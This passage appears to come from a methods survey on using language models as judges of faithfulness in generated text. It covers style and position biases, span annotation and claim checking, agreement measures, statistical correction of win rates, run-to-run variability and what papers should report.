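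#### Changing only the tone

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily style sways a judge when it compares two answers and when it scores each one alone. The researchers told another model to rewrite the answer a judge had rejected in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style while keeping the facts the same. The judges, four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then evaluated the pair again. On average, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing and 9% when scoring. The comparisons used both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

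When the same judges compared two answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well, they declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3% of comparisons. When they scored each answer separately, they gave both the same score in 84.6 to 93.2% of cases.

GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on the duplicated summaries in DiverseSumm. It recognised equal faithfulness far more reliably when it compared two summaries than when it scored each one alone. GPT-4 was a stronger judge than most of these models, and it is easier to see that repeated text adds nothing than to see that a change of tone adds nothing.

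### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their judges differed in strength. Some of the models that Liusie and colleagues tested could hardly use a ten-point scale, so comparison only had to outperform poor scoring. The judges in *The Comparative Trap* could score more reliably, and the choice between scoring and comparison mattered less for the better ones. On misleading pairs, scoring's advantage fell from 16.3 points with GPT-3.5 to 1.9 with GPT-4o.

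Seeing two texts together draws attention to their differences. Comparison therefore helps when the better text also looks better, which is probably common among ordinary chatbot answers, and hurts when the worse text looks better. The size of the quality gap also matters. When Tripathi and colleagues made the worse answer more assertive, comparative judgments worsened most if that answer broke only one or two of its three formatting instructions.

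Comparing two texts for faithfulness can help or mislead the judge. If two descriptions of a table differ only in one figure, seeing them together should help the judge find the figure to check. A fluent summary with an invented detail may mislead the judge when it is paired with a clumsy but accurate one. Fluency didn't always mislead GPT-4, which chose the clumsy summary in the Lee Johnson example.

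Neither *The Comparative Trap* nor *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested faithfulness. DiverseSumm did, and found that comparing two texts in both orders agreed with human judgments somewhat better than scoring each one alone. Comparison is therefore a reasonable default for judging which text is more faithful. Assessing each text separately is worth the extra calls when a weaker judge has to compare texts that differ a lot in style.

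### Scoring has an order effect of its own

A judge that scores one text at a time can still show position bias, by favouring a score because of its place in the prompt. Scoring prompts often include a rubric, a list that describes what each score means. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested six open judges with five-point rubrics and rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would then choose the score in each position about 20% of the time.

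On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option more often than the last, 27.8% to 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the two at nearly equal rates.

An instruction to ignore the order of the options reduced the measured bias by only about 1%. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Most of the judges showed more bias with two options than with three or five, so a simpler scale isn't a reliable solution.

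The order of the scores can also change which text ranks first. The study ranked four answers or summaries per prompt, once using the usual order and once using the average score over ten orders. The top-ranked text changed on 15 to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because texts often get the same whole-number score and averaging can separate them. That would fit the result for GPT-OSS-120B, whose top choice changed on 38.2% of the SummEval articles despite its weak position bias.

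Judges that score several criteria in one prompt are also sensitive to the order of the criteria. In the most extreme case, the order changed the average score for one criterion by 0.80 points on a five-point scale. A researcher who needs only a faithfulness score can avoid this by asking for that score alone. To reduce the effect of the order of the scores, a few random orders are enough. Among judges that benefited from reordering, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

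### Marking errors and checking claims

Like a pairwise verdict, a single score such as 3 out of 5 doesn't show what is wrong with a text or where. Two more detailed methods show both.

In claim checking, a model splits a text into separate claims and then decides whether the source supports each one. The sentence about the patient given amoxicillin makes four claims: that he is 45, that he is male, that he has a cough due to pneumonia, and that he is given amoxicillin. The record supports three of them, so the sentence scores 75%:

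claim score = supported claims / all claims

This score doesn't reward a system merely for saying less. In the earlier example, a judge counting errors preferred the system that reported three facts to the one that reported eight. On claim scores, the three-fact system would get 92% and the eight-fact system 95%. The method still ignores omissions, and its result depends on how the model divides the text into claims.

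In span annotation, a model marks the exact words that are wrong and labels the type of error. It suits errors such as an incorrect display size, where only one number in the sentence is wrong.

#### GPT-4 as an annotator

Kasner and Dušek used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 to list errors. For each error, the model had to write a reason first, then quote the exact words and label them incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. A program then found the quoted words in the text. The "misleading" label covered, for example, a statement that a phone is available in black when the data also list blue and grey.

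GPT-4 and the human annotators ranked the four systems in the same order, although GPT-4 found more errors in every system's texts. The table gives the correlation between error counts at three levels. The figures for two people come from 100 texts that two annotators marked.

| Level | GPT-4 and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Individual words | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Whole texts | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Averages for each type of data | 0.93 | 0.85 |

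GPT-4 agreed with a human annotator on the number of errors in a text about as closely as another annotator would. It was much less reliable at identifying the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4 and the annotators each marked about 21% of all words, but they gave the same label to only 6.3% of all words. If they had marked words independently at the same rates, they would have matched on about 2%.

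GPT-4 also labelled fewer additions than people did. It found an uncheckable claim in 25 to 45% of the open models' texts, while the annotators found one in 42 to 57%. GPT-4 may have missed some because they agreed with what it had learned in training, or it may have labelled them as contradictions, which it reported much more often than people did.

#### Newer annotators

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with six newer models on 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Fifty of 230 crowdworkers passed a qualifying test, and 45 of them annotated the texts.

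The best models, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, mostly agreed with a crowdworker at least as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other, which was a low standard. The researchers checked 216 of the models' marks without knowing which model had made them, and judged 49.5% fully correct. They judged 45.3% of 108 human marks correct. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because half of the models' marks came from a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles.

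Some of the models' mistakes came from being too strict, such as marking a rounded number as misleading. Others were misreadings, such as claiming that wind speeds were missing from the data when they were there. GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error but described it as accurate in its explanation.

Removing the detailed guidelines lowered Llama 3.3's agreement with the researchers' own marks from 0.20 to 0.11, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. Adding five worked examples helped Llama 3.3 but made DeepSeek-R1 worse.

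GPT-4o did poorly on the hotel highlights in *Real-World Summarization*. It marked 258 errors in one set of texts, where two groups of people marked 176 and 154. It agreed with either group less than half as much as the groups agreed with each other, on a measure that required the same words and the same type of error. People can find the task hard too. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, three researchers marked the errors themselves because they considered the task too complex for crowdworkers.

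### Cost and choice of protocol

The table gives the number of calls needed for 1,000 items. The comparison rows include every pair of systems. The last row assumes five claims per text, with one call to split the text and one call to check each claim.

| Protocol | Question it answers best | Two systems | Ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, random order | Which system is more faithful overall? | 1,000 | 45,000 |
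| Comparison, both orders | Which of these two texts is more faithful? | 2,000 | 90,000 |
| Scoring one text | Roughly how good is each text? | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Span annotation | Which words are wrong, and in what way? | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Claim checking | What share of the claims does the source support? | 12,000 | 60,000 |

PREPAIR makes one call per text to assess it, in addition to the comparison calls, and a researcher can reuse that assessment for every pair that includes the text.

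Span annotation needs longer replies than a one-letter verdict, but falling prices have more than made up for that. A thousand short comparisons cost about $20 at the price of the GPT-4 version that judged SCOPE. Kasner and colleagues estimate that annotating 1,000 texts cost $3.60 with o3-mini and $10.50 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with about $500 for crowdworkers.

A program can turn error lists into a pairwise verdict by counting the errors in each text and picking the one with fewer, but it can't recover an error count from a pairwise verdict. However, verdicts from error lists will be unreliable if half of the error marks are wrong, and a direct comparison may be better at telling two similar texts apart.

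A researcher comparing two systems can have GPT-4 compare their outputs across the whole test set to find out which system is more faithful, and mark error spans in a random sample to find out how often each one makes errors. With 200 texts from each system, an error rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, not counting the model's annotation mistakes. A person could also check every marked span in a sample of that size against the source and look for errors the model missed.

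## Testing the judge against people and correcting its results

A win rate shows which system the judge picks more often. A researcher needs human verdicts on some of the same pairs to find out whether people would agree. Duong and colleagues had such verdicts for 125 pairs but published only the totals. Even when the verdicts on each pair are available, a judge can score well on one measure of agreement and badly on another.

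### Three measures of agreement

Item-level agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can be high just because one verdict is common. GPT-4 called 85% of SCOPE's comparisons on E2E a tie, so a program that always answered "Tie" would match GPT-4 on 85% of them.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

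Chance agreement is the rate at which two judges would agree if each kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them to items at random. The program that always answers "Tie" has a kappa of 0.

The adjustment for chance agreement can be large. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed on 90.8% of items about whether an outcome was correct, but their kappa was only 0.453, which implies a chance agreement of about 83%. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on more than 93% of items, with kappas of 0.71 to 0.77. Both studies compare models with each other, but kappa is calculated the same way for a model and a person.

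For ratings on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

To measure system-level agreement, a researcher averages the judge's results for each system and checks whether this ranks the systems in the same order as people do. This ignores whether the judge and people agree on individual items, so it can conflict with the other measures. In an invented example, two judges each compare systems X and Y on the same 1,000 pairs, and people prefer X on 540 of them.

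| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where people prefer X | 135 | 100 |
| Errors where people prefer Y | 115 | 0 |
| Agreement with people | 75% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Pairs given to X | 520 | 440 |
| Winner | X | Y |

Judge 2 has higher agreement and kappa but picks the wrong winner, because its errors all count against X. Judge 1 makes more errors, but they go in both directions and mostly cancel.

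### People and models rating the same descriptions

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, measured agreement at both levels. They collected ratings for 8,280 English and 3,240 Spanish descriptions of small sets of facts. Four models and at least two crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 7 on omissions, additions, grammar and fluency. The models were given the same information as the crowdworkers, and were o3-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

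On individual English texts, the correlations between human and model ratings of omissions and additions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.5. For the six systems that entered every English task, the rank correlation between average human and model ratings was 0.94 for both omissions and additions. With six systems, this means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent systems. For omissions, people gave those two systems almost identical average ratings, 5.58 and 5.57.

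Each system's average covers 1,080 texts, so most random errors cancel out. The systems also differed a lot, with average human ratings for omissions ranging from 4.47 to 5.89. A judge that can rank six such systems may still fail to separate two similar ones, which is what it usually has to do when a paper compares a new method with its baseline.

The models also gave much higher ratings than people did. On additions, the six systems' average ratings ranged from 4.31 to 5.66 from people and from 5.92 to 6.83 from the models. Someone who saw only the models' ratings would think that most of the systems almost never added anything.

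Some disagreements may come from mistakes in the human ratings. One system, RDFpyrealb, builds sentences from handwritten rules, and both people and models rated its grammar and fluency lowest. The models ranked it higher than people did on accuracy. The models also put a set of older human-written descriptions in the top group for avoiding omissions, while people put them near the bottom. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that clumsy wording lowered people's ratings of accuracy. If so, a researcher who treats the human ratings as the truth would count correct model ratings as errors.

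The human raters agreed moderately well on the English texts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for omissions and 0.67 for additions. Sedoc and colleagues had already dropped workers who agreed poorly with the rest, which tends to raise these figures. Agreement was higher in Spanish, at 0.84 and 0.85, but they note that some Spanish raters may have used language models. If so, a high correlation between those ratings and a model's would be weak evidence that the model judges well.

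### A bias that overall agreement did not reveal

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) nearly reported a false result because of their judge. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* tests whether models describe facts less faithfully when the facts look wrong. In one case, the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620.

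They started from questions and answers about Czech and Slovak local knowledge and turned each pair into one to nine facts. For most items they also made a counterfactual version, which swapped in other real names, places or dates, and a fictional version, which used invented ones. Nine open models then described all 2,847 inputs in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany, producing 102,492 texts.

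A judge rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5, deducting points for omissions, unsupported claims and use of the wrong language. To test the judge, four of the researchers labelled 540 texts by hand. They used these labels to improve the prompt, always running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then froze the prompt, labelled another 108 texts and tried four other judge settings.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Same score as people, new texts |
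|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

DeepSeek did worst, even though Kochelka and colleagues had tuned the prompt on it. Its kappa dropped sharply on the new texts, and they suspect that the prompt fit the tuning texts too closely. The drop is somewhat uncertain, because DeepSeek's share of exact matches fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%, which could be chance in a sample of 108. It is much clearer that DeepSeek did worse than the other judges.

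Claude Opus 5 was too expensive for the full set, so Kochelka and colleagues used Kimi K3 as their main judge. For the 912 items that had all three versions, Kimi rated the counterfactual texts 0.049 points lower than the factual ones, a negligible difference on a five-point scale. DeepSeek's ratings differed by 0.177 points. If they had used only DeepSeek, they would have reported that models are clearly less faithful to facts they don't believe.

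DeepSeek's overall agreement did not reveal this problem, since its score was within one point of the human label on 80.9% of the tuning texts.

Even the small difference between Kimi's scores for factual and counterfactual texts may come from the judge. Kimi's scores were higher than the annotators' by 0.35 points on factual texts and by 0.16 on counterfactual ones. That gap of 0.19 is nearly four times the reported difference. Subtracting the gap from the reported difference would not correct it, because the researchers deliberately included many poor texts in the labelled sample.

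The GEM ratings show the opposite pattern. Averaged over the six systems, people rated counterfactual texts 0.39 points lower than factual ones on additions, but the models rated them only 0.13 lower. The models' scores were close to the maximum of 7, which left less room for differences. Since the bias can go either way, a researcher has to check agreement separately for each group the study compares.

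Extra information in the prompt can also make a judge worse. When the researchers told DeepSeek whether each input was factual, counterfactual or fictional, its scores rose by 0.148 points and its weighted kappa fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's results hardly changed.

The human labels are also limited because each text has one final label and none of the annotators spoke Upper Sorbian. That language accounts for a quarter of the texts but 80% of the cases where Kimi's and DeepSeek's scores were four points apart. Many of those disputes were about language or format, so they are weak evidence of how well either judge checks facts.

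### Pairs with a known better text

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested pairwise judging directly with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of texts. Each pair comes with a source, and one text is known to be better. In 500 of the pairs, the texts differ in faithfulness. Half of these pairs are answers to questions and half are summaries.

The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the better text both times. Guessing at random would score 25%, and always picking the same position would score 0%.

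| Judge | Faithfulness of answers | Faithfulness of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 58.0% |
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% |

MiniCheck is a small model built only to detect unsupported claims. It scores each text separately, and a program picks the one with the higher score. It nearly matched o1 on answers and beat it by 11 points on summaries. A specialised checker can therefore be a better choice than a much larger general model.

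Summaries were harder than answers for every judge in the table. Their sources were about four times as long, averaging 1,754 tokens against 414 for answers. The summary pairs also rely on existing human annotations, while in many of the answer pairs a model told to be unfaithful had written the worse text. Such deliberate errors may be easier to spot than those a system makes by accident.

A majority vote of three judges rarely beat the best of the three. The judges often disagreed, and their Krippendorff's alpha barely exceeded 0.2 even on the easiest part of the test.

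The judges tested on the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier. Later scores will be harder to interpret because developers now train on the benchmark's pairs. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs for training. A high score on those pairs would be poor evidence of a model's ability if the model had already seen them.

*C2-Faith* (2026) plants errors in chains of reasoning and also checks for false alarms on unaltered chains. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected 94.7% of the errors but also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains. The paper recommends o4-mini, which detected slightly fewer errors (92.0%) but was better at telling altered chains from unaltered ones.

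In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to catch answers that cite an outdated internet standard. Their test also includes correct answers that cite the same standard at a date when it was still in force. An open model in their pilot study objected to almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have scored very well on a test containing only errors.

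An incomplete record could also mislead newer judges. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given the texts of both standards, but only 9 when the prompt also included a record that wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

### How much agreement is enough

People disagree with one another, so no judge can match all of them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares the judge's agreement with people to the typical level of agreement among people. It computes a z-score, the number of standard deviations the judge is above or below that level. A score between −1 and 1 puts the judge within the human range, and a score below −1 means it disagrees with people too much.

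This is a reasonable first test, but it needs several people per item, and SCOPE's human study had only one. It is easier to pass when the annotators vary widely. It also doesn't detect errors that all favour one system, so the second invented judge could pass it.

Agreement among model judges is no substitute for testing them against people. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) compared majority votes of model judges with known labels. A panel of six was wrong on 19.4% of the items in HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection. A panel of 17 was wrong on 34.3% of the items in Chatbot Arena, which uses people's preferences between chatbot answers. The judges may have learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes.

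Ba and colleagues propose a score for identifying doubtful verdicts. It rises when the panel is undecided, when a judge's confidence doesn't match the other judges' answers, and when changes such as swapping the order shift the verdict. Among the half of HaluEval items with the lowest scores, the error rate was 7.9%. A simpler measure of uncertainty did almost as well, at 8.1%. Either could help a researcher decide which items to have people check.

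Changing the judge is another useful check. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.6 as the judge raised the failure rates of all nine models, but their ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.88).

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study of questions that the supplied documents only partly answer, tested its first judge on too few labelled answers to show how lenient the judge was. The judge, a Claude Haiku model, agreed with the author on 19 of 20 answers, but with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 75%. It also found a difference between two systems. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.08.

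### Correcting a win rate

If a researcher knows how often the judge errs in each direction, a formula can remove the effect of those errors on the win rate. Take the simplest case, in which both people and the judge must choose X or Y. Three quantities describe the judge:

- w is the share of all pairs on which the judge picks X.
- s is the share on which it picks X when people prefer X.
- t is the share on which it picks Y when people prefer Y.

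Let π be the share of pairs on which people prefer X. The judge's choices of X consist of correct choices and mistakes:

w = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (w + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Suppose the judge picks X on 60% of pairs. If s and t are both 0.80, people prefer X on 0.40 / 0.60 = 67% of pairs. If s is 0.90 and t is 0.70, they prefer X on 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%, so the systems are equal. The judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs in both cases. A paper that reports only a 60% win rate and 80% agreement therefore doesn't show whether X is better.

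The formula also corrects the second invented judge's result. That judge picked X on 440 of the 540 pairs where people preferred X, so s is 0.815. Its t is 1, so the corrected share is 0.44 / 0.815 = 54%, which matches the human verdicts.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that win rates have the same bias.

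Allowing ties gives the judge three possible verdicts, so a researcher correcting its results has to estimate six error rates instead of two, such as how often the judge picks X when people call a tie.

#### What uncertainty in s and t does

In practice, s and t come from a limited number of human labels. If people preferred X on m₁ of the labelled pairs and Y on m₂, and the judge assessed n other pairs, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

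[w(1 − w)/n + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)² t(1 − t)/m₂] / (s + t − 1)²

The first term is the ordinary sampling error of the win rate, and the other two come from the human labels. Dividing by the denominator makes all three larger.

The table applies this to the case with w = 0.60 and s = t = 0.80. The judge assesses 1,000 pairs, and people label a random sample of 200 other pairs.

| Estimate of how often people prefer X | Result | Approximate 95% interval |
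|---|---|---|
| Judge's win rate, uncorrected | 60% | 57–63% |
| Corrected, if s and t were known exactly | 67% | 62–72% |
| Corrected, with s and t from the 200 labels | 67% | 56–77% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 67% | 60–73% |
| Human labels adjusted with the judge's verdicts | 67% | 61–72% |

The uncorrected win rate has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the correct value. The corrected estimate is less precise than the 200 human labels alone. Running the judge on more pairs would barely improve its precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from s and t.

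The last row uses PPI++, a method that Fiedler compares with the correction. It starts from the human result on the labelled pairs and adjusts it:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the other pairs − judge's share on the labelled pairs)

The weight λ is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the human labels more closely, and a weight of 0 ignores the verdicts. In this example, the 1,000 judge verdicts narrow the interval only from about 13 points to 11, so with a judge of this quality, most of the information still comes from the human labels.

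#### Reusing old labels

The correction is more attractive when the human labels already exist. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that s and t from one set of items can correct results on another, even if X wins more often in one set than in the other. This holds only if the judge's error rates depend only on the right answer.

Fiedler tested what happens when that assumption fails. The judges marked answers to exam questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology, with Mistral Large as judge, s + t − 1 was 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's. When the correction used the same s and t for both models, one comparison ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

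The formula divides by s + t − 1, so a low value magnifies such mistakes. An error of one percentage point in the win rate becomes 1.7 points when s + t − 1 is 0.60, and 10 points when it is 0.10. It equals the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so DeepSeek-V3.1's results in *C2-Faith* give 0.947 − 0.296 = 0.65.

A single pair of error rates may not fit every method that a researcher compares against the same baseline. Error rates measured on SCOPE's texts would probably be too low for context-aware decoding, whose texts are closer to the baseline's.

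### Getting the same result twice

A judge can also give different verdicts when it repeats the same comparison. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that question. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a few questions caused most of the variation.

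The paper states that about one in seven verdicts would change in a rerun. The rate is probably higher, because either the first or the second verdict can be the unusual one. An average of 13.6% implies that roughly 14 to 24% of pairs of runs would give different verdicts. The program also varied the order of the answers between runs, so position bias may explain part of the variation.

A majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Voting makes the verdict on a single pair more stable, but it can't correct a bias present in every run. In a comparison of two systems, random variation between runs matters mainly when the test set is small. If the verdict on each pair had a 13.6% chance of going against that pair's majority, the standard deviation of the win margin would be about 2 points with 1,000 pairs and 7 points with 100.

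Current judges also vary between runs. When Kochelka and colleagues ran the same prompt twice on 540 texts, 11.1% of DeepSeek's scores and 8.9% of Kimi's changed, but each model's average score moved by less than 0.02 points.

Human evaluations can be even harder to repeat. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) studies three experiments that two other teams had each repeated. In one, three systems produced explanations of fact-checks, and people ranked the systems by how well the explanations covered the important points. Scores from the first repetition had a correlation of 1.00 with the original scores, and scores from the second had a correlation of −0.54.

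Huidrom and Belz then gave the task to three groups of language models. The models' results had correlations of 0.84 to 0.99 with the original results, and −0.66 to 0.01 with those of the second repetition. In a study of meeting summaries, the models' results again agreed with those of the original and one repetition. Huidrom and Belz conclude that models can help decide which human result to believe, if the models agree strongly with one another and with one of the conflicting human results.

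This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because a correlation over three systems has only three data points, and models can share a mistake with the original annotators. The experiments also tested judgments of qualities such as coverage and informativeness, so they don't show that models could settle a dispute about faithfulness.

Another problem with the fact-checking study was that its raw responses were public but the program that turned them into scores was not. Both teams wrote their own version and got different scores for the original experiment, and Huidrom and Belz's version differed slightly again.

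Nobody can repeat the SCOPE calls now that OpenAI has withdrawn that version of GPT-4, and a replacement judge has its own s and t. Even with access to the same model, researchers may not be able to repeat the calls exactly. Shah and colleagues reached three of their judges through a service that sets the temperature, which controls randomness, but doesn't report it.

### What a paper should publish

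The most informative short report is a table that crosses the human verdicts with the judge's. This invented example has 200 pairs:

| | Judge: X wins | Judge: tie | Judge: Y wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: X wins | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| People: tie | 20 | 45 | 15 | 80 |
| People: Y wins | 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 70 | 45 | 200 |

People and the judge both give X a win margin of 20 points, and their totals are similar. But they agree on only 130 of the 200 pairs (65%, kappa 0.46). A reader can calculate these figures, and the error rates needed for a correction, from the nine counts.

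Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting s + t − 1 for each system and how much it differs between them. To let others check the rest, a paper should also publish:

- the exact model version, the dates of the calls, and the settings for temperature and reasoning
- the full prompt, with at least one source written out exactly as the judge received it
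- both texts, their order and the judge's raw reply for every pair
- the instructions for the human annotators, the number of people per pair and their agreement with one another
- the results of a repeated run and of a judge from another company, at least on a sample
- the program that turns the replies into the published figures

The raw replies are especially valuable once a model is no longer available. If Duong and colleagues had published GPT-4's verdict on every ToTTo pair, someone could still have people label a random sample of those pairs and measure GPT-4's error rates. The two dozen sample pairs in the paper can't be used for this because SCOPE won all of them.
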